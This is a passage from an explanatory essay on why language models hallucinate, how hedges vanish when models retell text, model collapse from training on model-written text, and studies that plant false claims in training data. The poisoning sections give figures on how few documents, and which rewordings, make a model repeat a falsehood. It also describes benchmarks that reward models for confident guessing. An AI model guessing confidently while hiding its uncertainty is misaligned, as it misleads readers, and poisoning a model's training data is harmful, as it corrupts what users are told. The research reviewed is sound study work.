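Text with little evidence behind it does less harm if it is worded as uncertain, but models often leave the uncertainty out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and test models. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI.

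The first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a corpus, produces some errors even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by also using the model to classify statements, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They show that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it classifies. Classifying is hard when facts follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, for example, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

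Developers then refine the model, and could in principle teach it to say "I don't know". But most of the tests they use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model taking a 100-question test knows 60 of the answers and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| | Admits what it doesn't know | Guesses |
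|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 36 |
| Score with one point per right answer | 60 | 64 |
| Score if each wrong answer also costs a point | 60 | 28 |
| Share of stated answers that are true | 100% | 64% |

Under the usual scoring, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any chance at all is better than admitting ignorance. Even a random birthday, with p = 1/365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If each wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns p − k(1−p), which is positive only when

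p > k / (1+k).

A model should then guess only if it is more than 50 percent sure when k = 1, and more than 75 percent sure when k = 3.

The usual scoring also rewards precise guesses. An answer like "sometime in autumn" can be true and still earn nothing if the question asks for a date. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

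Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their calculation shows that the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much of models' overconfidence comes from that incentive. Developers also train models for things other than test scores, and repeated training on model-written text may affect confidence separately.

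The last row of the table matters most to someone who reads the answers later. If the model admits ignorance, its 60 statements are all reliable. If it guesses, it makes 100 statements with a precision of 0.64, and the reader can't tell from the wording which 36 are false. Even when a model admits ignorance, little trace of it may remain in the record, since few people would publish a page to say that a chatbot didn't know something.

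### What gets lost in retelling

A claim may pass through several models before a person reads it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They gave the story to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 retellings. They ran 100 of these chains.

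On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings, and the story shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, and the council's vote count in 30 percent of them. Details that help a reader weigh the story disappeared fastest. About half of the hedges and the claims of named officials were gone after one retelling, while quotations and percentages took up to three retellings to fall by half. When the researchers asked the model at the end to write for a human reader, it restored almost none of the lost details.

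Other chains began with a text that set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 retellings, the texts retained an average of 0.9 of the three views. The original presented them as positions that people hold, but the model increasingly presented them as a framework for understanding the issue. It seldom took a side, but only 59 percent of the final texts still acknowledged that each option has drawbacks.

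Few real claims pass through a hundred models, but hedges and quotations disappeared so early in the experiment that a summary of a summary could be enough to lose them. The experiment used only one model and told it to share the important parts, which encourages cutting. A different model or instruction might preserve more.

Losing hedges does not make every claim sound more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "biological certainty". On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, all ten were close to 4.4. The four most tentative versions had gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, while the five most emphatic had lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

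Retelling alone does not make text more and more confident, at least with this model and instruction. It makes a tentative falsehood sound firmer, but it makes an emphatic falsehood or a well-supported truth sound milder. This counts against a simple version of the prediction that confidence rises without accuracy.

The cost is that tone stops carrying information. Suppose that half of all claims start out tentative and are true 60 percent of the time, while the other half start out emphatic and are true 90 percent of the time. Someone who reads the original wording can tell the two kinds apart. After enough retellings they sound almost the same, and the best a reader can do is to give every claim a 75 percent chance. Carol's yes-or-no choice had the same flaw. (In the sweetener experiment itself, the original tone said nothing about the evidence, since all ten versions stated the same facts.)

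Ghafouri and Ferrara then gave people either an original text or a version that had been retold 100 times. Readers found the retold texts more credible and polished but less balanced, and they recalled the facts less accurately. Some of the loss in recall was probably unavoidable, since readers can't remember details that the text no longer contains. The gain in credibility is more worrying, because the retold texts had lost most of the quotations, figures and hedges that would have let readers judge them.

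### How much evidence lies behind a sentence

Suppose a web page gives an official's date of birth as 30 September 1961 and names no source. The date may come from a reporter who saw the birth certificate, a model that guessed because its tests rewarded guessing, or a local newspaper whose "reportedly" was dropped two summaries ago. The sentence could read the same in all three cases. An exact date may still be a guess, and a confident tone may only reflect how a model restates text.

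Knowing that a model wrote the page would help a little, since the results from newspapers suggest that a reader should then check names, dates and quotations more carefully. But the reader still wouldn't know whether the model was tidying up someone's first-hand report or filling a gap with a guess, and human authors can copy a chatbot's guesses into their own prose.

A named source would help much more, because the reader could follow it to the birth certificate or find that it leads to no evidence. If the source was lost in retelling, the reader can look for an earlier version of the claim. Without either, a second page with the same date adds little, since both pages may repeat the same guess.

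## What training on model-written text does to a model

A page with a guessed date of birth may end up in the next model's training corpus, along with many other pages that models wrote. Over several generations, this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces the loss to three kinds of error. First, any finite set of texts leaves some things out. Second, a model may be unable to represent everything in its training text, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks. Third, the training procedure may settle on a poor fit when a better one exists. These errors build up because each generation learns from text that already contains the errors of earlier ones.

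Sampling alone can remove rare items, and the losses grow over generations. Suppose a fact appears on one page in a thousand. If a thousand new pages replace the old ones in each generation, with every fact as common as before on average, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 73 percent after five generations and 84 percent after ten. A fact that starts on ten pages has only an 18 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations. Rare items that survive become more common. After ten generations, a surviving item that started on one page appears on about six, whether it is true or false.

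### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Fitting adds to the damage. Suppose that published estimates of the size of a crowd form a bell curve, centred on the true figure of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. A program draws n of these estimates, fits a new bell curve to them, draws n new estimates from that curve, and so on. The estimates in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the centre of the curve they came from, so the fitted curve is a little too narrow on average. After t generations,

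average variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t.

The centre also moves, because the mean of a sample is never exactly the centre of the curve. Its average squared distance from the true figure is

original variance × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t).

The two expressions add up to the original variance, so all the variety that the curve loses turns into error in its centre.

| Generations | Variance left, n = 10 | Variance left, n = 100 | Variance left, n = 1,000 |
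|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |

With ten estimates per generation, the curve has a standard deviation of about 7 after 50 generations, and its centre is typically about 100 away from the truth. Someone who saw only the latest estimates would see them agree closely on a wrong figure. This happens even though nobody follows a majority and no step favours one figure over another.

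Statisticians often correct the narrowness by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance. This keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but only because a few runs become extremely wide. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero. In a typical run with n = 10, about 0.3 percent of the variance is left after 50 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter, because developers train only one sequence of models.

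### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained the model further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset, and continued for nine generations.

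Shumailov and colleagues tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on model text raised it again. The models remained usable, though. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

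Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with a growing number of passages that the first model would never have produced. The experiment probably exaggerates how fast rare material disappears, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This method selects against rare wording, in addition to any sampling drift.

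### Keeping the old data

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that on the web, new pages are added to old ones. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of short children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier text or was added to it.

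When new model-written stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse and worse at predicting real stories. By the eighth generation, one model produced the garbled phrase "would measure how much she lovedk". When the old stories stayed in the corpus, prediction stayed as good as before or improved. The growth of the corpus does not fully explain this difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when an equally large collection of new model text replaced the old stories.

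The same pattern follows from a mathematical model in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data from earlier generations. Take the squared error of the first generation as 1. Each new batch of data contains random errors. If the old data stay, the batch for generation i makes up only one part in i of the corpus, so it shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total can never exceed

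1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

| Generation | New batch replaces old data | Growing pool of new model text replaces old data | Old data kept (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to a much wider family of statistical models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that keeping all earlier data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But the proof depends on technical assumptions about the model, and the paper also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

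*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves, for bell curves, that mixing a gradually shrinking share of real data into each generation fails in the long run. The results probably differ because Barzilai and Shamir also keep the early model text, which is still close to the original.

Keeping old pages also protects individual claims. Suppose five pages give an official's date of birth, and one of them is wrong. If five new pages replace them in every round, each copying a random page from the round before, all five pages give the same date after about four rounds on average, and that date is wrong one time in five. If the old pages stay and new pages are added one at a time, each copying a random earlier page, both dates always remain. The share of pages with the wrong date eventually settles, and it settles above one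 half only one time in sixteen.

Keeping the old data gives only limited protection. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept it and repeated the experiment with an image model trained on faces, error still rose slowly, and the model seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Old data also can't protect facts it doesn't contain. For example, there may be no page about an official who took office this year from before models wrote much of the web.

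Keeping the data stable seems to matter more than whether people wrote the original text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks of models that learn from each other. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing, as long as that other model learns only from stable sources. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model without a stable source.

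### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Under some definitions, a model collapses when its error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Others concern whether the model loses variety, loses rare items, or produces things that were never in the real data. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because error had stopped rising.

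Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reported that as little as 1 percent of synthetic data (their term for data that don't come from the real source) can cause collapse. They mean that beyond some point, more data no longer improves the model. For a simple statistical model with plenty of data, they derive

error ≈ noise × d/n + p²c²,

where d is the number of quantities to learn, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic data are. The first term falls as n grows, but the second doesn't.

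With noise and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1 percent sets a floor of 0.0001. The first term is larger than this until there are 10,000 examples per quantity, so the floor would be hard to notice. At a share of 24 percent, which Visokay and colleagues estimate for web pages, the floor is 0.058, and the first term falls to that level at about 17 examples per quantity. Model text that is mostly accurate would have a much smaller c², and so a lower floor.

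These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two teams make different assumptions about mistakes. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation model, mistakes are random and get smaller as batches get larger. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that all synthetic examples share one mistake, which stays the same size however many examples there are. Real models probably make both kinds. The mistakes that models from different companies share are closer to the second kind, so adding more text from those models would not average them out.

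Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of stories from a dataset and stories written by another GPT-2 model. The model-written stories slowed the improvement that came from more data. They did not observe a plateau, but expected one with larger datasets.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that model-written web text will not make future models useless, because developers keep real data, add more of it and filter it better. They expect some rare material to disappear, but don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation study, so this forecast comes from one side of the dispute. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues still call the experimental evidence on the severity of collapse fragmented, and they are building a common test to address this.

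The forecast relies partly on drift being slow in a large corpus. In the simplest model of drift, the time until one item has replaced all others grows with the number of items drawn in each generation. Public text contains roughly a quadrillion tokens, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing a total collapse. That is reassuring about language as a whole, but much less so about an obscure fact like the official's date of birth, where the relevant sample is the five pages that mention it.

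### More confident, but no better informed

A model can keep its knowledge but convey it less reliably. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answer the same 3,000 trivia questions in each of five rounds, training it on its own answers each time. After each round, they tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. Confidence changed, but the original model was already overconfident, at 96.3 percent on average, which left little room for a rise to show. Sumit and colleagues therefore rescaled the original model's confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same rescaling to the later models. After five rounds, the rescaled confidence averaged 4.9 percentage points higher than accuracy.

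Accuracy also fell from 86.7 to 80.0 percent on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident.

A model can train on its own answers without becoming more confident or giving less varied answers. If it draws answers exactly according to its own probabilities and trains on each one once, the expected change is zero, just as a sampler on average repeats each claim at its existing share. The standard loop trained on every answer twice, which caused most of the rise in confidence. It also cut off the least likely words when the model wrote its answers, which explained the rest. This cut-off grew stronger as the model became more confident, leaving only the most likely word available in 73 percent of steps at the start and 90 percent after five rounds. In a single run without either feature, the variety of the model's answers stayed the same.

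They also tried several remedies. In the table's middle column, positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers underconfidence. The last column shows how often the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The original model's figure was 71.1 percent.

| Change to the loop | Confidence minus accuracy after five rounds | More confident when right |
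|---|---|---|
| None | +4.9 points | 70.4% |
| Train on each answer once | −1.7 | 72.7% |
| Ignore words the model already predicts confidently | −1.9 | 71.4% |
| Reward the model for spreading its probability more widely | 0.0 | 71.5% |
| Give confidently predicted words less weight | −13.2 | 74.2% |
| Train on two answers per question, without the cut-off | −6.9 | 74.2% |
| Replace half the answers with correct ones from the dataset | −19.0 | 72.0% |

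Accuracy stayed between 56 and 57 percent in every case. Mixing in real data, the usual defence against collapse, made the model's confidence far too low. Rescaling its confidence again largely fixed this. Sumit and colleagues chose the new scale to match the original model's average uncertainty, so they didn't need correct answers. The best combination was to give confidently predicted words less weight in training and then rescale.

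A remedy for collapse can increase overconfidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model can avoid collapse by training only on outputs it is confident in. Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version, keeping the half of the answers that the model was more confident in each round. In their only run of this test, the model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, compared with 0.3 points underconfident when they kept a random half.

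The changes are small, and most of the comparisons rest on three runs of one small model. The study also measured the probabilities the model gave to answer letters rather than how certain its sentences sounded, and readers of the public record see only the sentences.

### When facts fail before fluency

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, did find a loss of knowledge. They repeatedly trained another small model, Gemma 3 1B, on Wikipedia text and its own continuations of that text, and tested it on five school and general-knowledge subjects. When the model's own text made up 25 or 50 percent of the training data, it gradually lost accuracy but still gave fluent answers in the right format. At 100 percent, it soon produced gibberish.

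When 25 percent of the training text was model-written, the model correctly answered a question about Spanish motives in the Americas in the fourth generation, with a probability of 0.945. It gave a wrong answer in the sixth generation, with a probability of 0.936, and was still giving it in the tenth, with 0.982. When all of the training text was model-written, the model was writing nonsense by the fourth generation, with a probability of only 0.078. The 25 percent mixture may be more dangerous for someone who relies on the answers, because the wrong answer looks normal.

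Single examples can mislead, though. The original model answered a question about Indian religion incorrectly. Training on the 25 percent mixture corrected the answer for several generations before it became wrong again.

The experiment also had no run with only human text, so it can't separate the effect of model text from that of repeated training on a narrow set of articles, which could account for part of the loss. Keisha and colleagues found that accuracy on world religions fell about 15 times more slowly when they chose Wikipedia passages related to that subject, with the same share of model text. A model seems to retain facts better when its new training text covers the same subject.

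### Models that train on one another's text

A real corpus contains text from many models, and training on that text can carry knowledge from one model to another. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) gave two copies of the same model some shared text from books. They also gave one copy a private set of science questions and the other a private set of school mathematics problems. In every generation, both copies wrote new text and then trained on the combined output, mixed with some of their original data.

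The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B after 15 generations. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, so lower is better.

| | Loss at the start | No model text | Half model text | All model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
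| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training text was model-written, each model improved greatly on the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. Repeated training on human text alone made each model worse at the subject it had not been trained on, which supports the suspicion about the Gemma experiment.

The models also became more alike. When half the training text was model-written, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on the science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on the mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 means identical. Without model-written text, similarity fell on both. Training on each other's text passes information between the models, which also makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Errors could have spread the same way, but the experiment did not track individual errors.

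Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model for training. After each round, they pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it again. A single model trained on all the text did best at first. Over ten rounds, four models predicted real text best on average, and with a larger model the best number was 16. Adding 10 percent real text in every round helped, especially with only one model, but it hardly changed which number was best.

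Using more models also meant that each one was trained on less text, and training on less bad text does less harm. Further tests by Hodel and West suggest that this doesn't explain the whole benefit. Their 16 models differed because each was trained on different text, whereas the big developers train on much the same web pages. Sixteen commercial models could therefore offer much less protection than 16 models with separate sources.

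### How sampling can turn into following the majority

Sampling drift does not systematically favor the majority, but developers rarely use pure sampling. They usually set the temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely, or exclude unlikely ones, because the text then tends to read better.

Suppose a model has learned exactly how common a false claim and a true one are, and the two differ by a single word. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. If the false claim is on 60 percent of pages, its odds are 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 2.25 to 1, so the false claim appears on 69 percent of the pages the model writes. If each later model trains only on the previous model's pages and writes at the same temperature, the share rises to 84 and then 96 percent. If each writer instead repeats the majority claim from five pages, the shares are almost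 the same (68, 81 and 95 percent). A false claim that starts on 20 percent of pages falls to 6 and then 0.4 percent, and following the majority again has a similar effect.

The way a model writes can turn a sampler into a majority reader, which links model collapse to information cascades. Some experiments fit this picture. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when new text replaced old, error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase the same sentence repeatedly without any retraining. When the models always chose the likeliest word, they soon fell into a loop, for instance alternating between "begin" and "start". When they sampled words randomly, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

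Overconfidence from self-training also resembles a cascade. Training twice on a single sampled answer gives it too much weight as evidence, much as a naive counter gives too much weight to a copied page. Confidence then rises without accuracy, which matches the second of the six predictions. But a single rescaling undid most of that rise, whereas under the sixth prediction naive counters should be harder to correct. Rescaling only lowers the model's confidence and doesn't correct its wrong answers.

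Dohmatob and colleagues derive a fixed error floor that comes from a mistake shared by all the synthetic data. More data don't remove it, so by the test of record size it looks more like a cascade than like drift, although nobody in their model follows anybody else.

Independent evidence helps against both model collapse and information cascades, but to correct a cascade it has to bear on the claim being repeated. A random tenth of the original articles helps a lot against model collapse because it restores the general variety of the language. It doesn't help correct a claim about an official whom none of those articles mention.

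A model can also pick up a falsehood without losing any variety. A model that learns the wrong date of birth from five agreeing pages may keep its full vocabulary, fluency and other knowledge, so its perplexity would hardly change. To detect this kind of error, researchers have to run a test like the one described earlier, but plant the known falsehood in the training text.

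## How a repeated false claim becomes a model's answer

Several teams have planted false claims in training text, varied how often the claims appear, and checked whether the model then repeats them. A few hundred or a few thousand documents are often enough to make it do so, even in a very large corpus. But the number of copies only partly explains whether a model repeats a claim, and a model that repeats a falsehood doesn't always act on it.

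### How many copies it takes

In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on text that repeated false claims about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 times each. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96 to 100 percent of direct tests. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to accept a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible claims took more documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the rate of belief in false facts rose from 8 percent with one training document per fact to 28 percent with 100, but only to 32 percent with 500.

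These numbers differ partly because completing a sentence much like those in the training text is easier than defending the claim in an open-ended answer. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether models use what they recite. In their game, a board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is in a given group of four. A fixed rule then picks a city from the answers. Compared with the same training on true capitals, training on false ones raised the share of games ending on the false capital by only 2 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 3 to 26 points. The two changes can differ because a mixture of true and false answers can lead to a third city.

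False text can affect a model's output even when it is a tiny part of the corpus. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes a 2025 medical study by Alber and colleagues, who replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 percent, or about 2,000 articles) with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent. This effect is modest, and it concerns harmful medical text in general, so it doesn't show how often the model repeated any one claim. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu found that one model scored only 0.3 points lower on a broad knowledge test after training on false capitals than after training on true ones.

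Variety of wording can matter as well as the number of copies. *Believe It or Not* kept the amount of training constant but replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 that the model saw more often. Belief in one false claim fell from 80 to 50 percent, but belief in more plausible claims changed little. Developers usually remove exact duplicates from a corpus before training. Rewritten copies are more likely to stay in, and language models make them easy to produce.

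### When the training text contradicts itself

On the web, a false claim usually competes with the true one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the atomic number of gold or the year the First World War ended. They varied the share of statements that were false. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the models' answers matched neither the true nor the false version. The third column of the table leaves these out, assuming they made up 30 percent of all answers.

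| False share of the training text | False answers | False share of answers that matched either version | A sampler | A majority reader of five pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% | 50% | 50% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% | 90–100% | 99–100% |

The results are close to those of a sampler that retains some of its prior knowledge. A naive counter given thousands of statements, nine in ten of them true, would almost never give the false answer. The fit is only approximate, because small models may get some of these questions wrong without any planted text. The averages also hide what happens to individual facts. Churina and colleagues found that a model's preference often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped abruptly, so a false share of 10 percent could mean that the model had switched completely on a tenth of the questions.

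In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) ran a cleaner test on models with no earlier knowledge. The training text consisted of mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then totaled the probability that the model gave to every solution that could have appeared, and measured the correct solution's share. A sampler would give the correct solution exactly 50 percent.

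When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 49 percent in a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 49 to 51 percent in models with up to 3 billion. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59 percent in the smaller model and about 55 to 57 percent in the larger ones. The correct solution therefore had some advantage over random errors but generally none over consistent ones. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a calculation.

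The model gave scattered errors less weight than their share of the solutions, even when they were in the majority. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, sampling in proportion to frequency would give the correct solution a 20 percent share. The model gave it 36 percent, or about 31 percent when counting only solutions of equal length.

The model favored a consistent false rule more often once that rule was more common than the truth. When the false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of pairs. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would give the more common solution a higher probability in every pair, so these results don't mean that the model overstated how common the false rule was. But if the model then always writes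 the likeliest words, the less common answer disappears from its output.

Correct solutions in mathematics follow a rule that a model can learn, which may be why they had an advantage over random errors. A date of birth follows no rule, so the true date has no such advantage. Suppose two pages give an official's correct date and five others each give a different wrong one. The correct date is still the most common, because the errors are scattered. But if the five pages copied the same wrong date from one source, as in the earlier example, it outnumbers the correct date five to two.

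### Which sources a model learns from

A model can also learn more from some texts than from others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies that contradicted each other on every detail. One set might be written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, with five biographies per person in each. They trained Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta, on both sets and checked which version it gave a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each style half the time.

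| Preferred text | Other text | Preference for birth dates | Average over five kinds of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 80% | 64% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 78% | 61% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 75% | 60% |

In another family of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. Li and colleagues found that the model favoured sources that agreed with other texts, although the preference would make sense if newspapers are more often right than novels about such things. They attributed biographies to invented newspapers and made one group of papers agree with most other texts about some of the people. The model then also favoured those papers on other people, about whom no other training text supported either side. When nine texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers, the model came to prefer novels.

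Agreement is a good guide to reliability as long as most texts are right and independent. If many pages copy one error, the sources that repeat it will look more reliable than the one in which the claim was checked. The preference for formal, well-spelled text also gives pages written by models an advantage, because they rarely contain spelling mistakes, even when their evidence is weak.

*Taken out of context* (2023) gave models evidence about which of two sources was more reliable. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, published conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the training text also included demonstrations of how some of the chatbots behaved. The models learned to repeat descriptions from the outlet that more often matched the demonstrations. For most claims on the web, though, the training text contains no comparable demonstrations.

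Tracking which texts are reliable can help a model predict its training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the rest of the page better. The labels are only a rough measure of bad reporting, because an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

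Training resembles sampling more than naive counting, with some preference for sources that look reliable. This preference doesn't make it Bayesian, because a model that estimates reliability from agreement can give extra weight to sources that copy each other. None of these experiments replaced copies with independent reports while keeping the shares the same, so it remains unclear whether training ever discounts reworded copies.

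### A false story with changing numbers

A model may learn a part of a false text that a fact-checker would not look for. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.8 percent of the training tokens. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Its answers mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number as 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

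A second experiment changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 7 of 12 answers. Passages with the number 183 and the correct legal wording never led to it, although the model often repeated 183.

These are small samples about a single story, but they suggest another way copies can go unnoticed. If someone publishes an answer that says police arrested 13 people for arson, it will look like a separate report, and a later reader might take the different numbers as a sign that the two reports are independent.

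### Why obscure errors last

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the later stage of training, when developers refine the model, can make it repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can test for popular myths because people have compiled lists of them, and users ask about these myths often enough for wrong answers to attract attention.

Suppose reviewers correct a million answers. If one question in 10,000 is about a particular myth, they will see it about 100 times. If one in 100 million is about the official's date of birth, they have a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. Even if they saw it, they would need to know the right date to correct it. Correcting the myth doesn't help with the date, except by making the model more likely to express uncertainty.

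An error can persist in a model if nobody corrects it. After models had learned false capitals for some countries, Tian and Rizoiu trained them for another 2,048 rounds on text that did not mention those countries. The models then gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals worked much better. In one experiment, models trained this way preferred the true capital in at least 96 percent of direct tests.

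Yet those corrected models couldn't use the facts. They picked the right city in 11 percent of games, which is no better than chance, while models that had never learned the false capitals were right 88 percent of the time after the same correction. In that experiment, the original training text contained the false statements in place of the true ones. When it contained both, as the web usually does, corrected models were right in 83 percent of games. Both results come from one model, so the damage may be larger or smaller in others.

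Churina and colleagues found that, with equal exposure to false statements, common facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones. Outside the laboratory, exposure is far from equal. An enormous number of pages correctly name the capital of France, and someone would soon notice an error, but a false date for a minor official may be the only one published.

### A microscope technique that does not exist

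The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but has no meaning. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to scans of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Retraction Watch (2025) shows how the error could arise in a 1959 article, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across both columns would join them.

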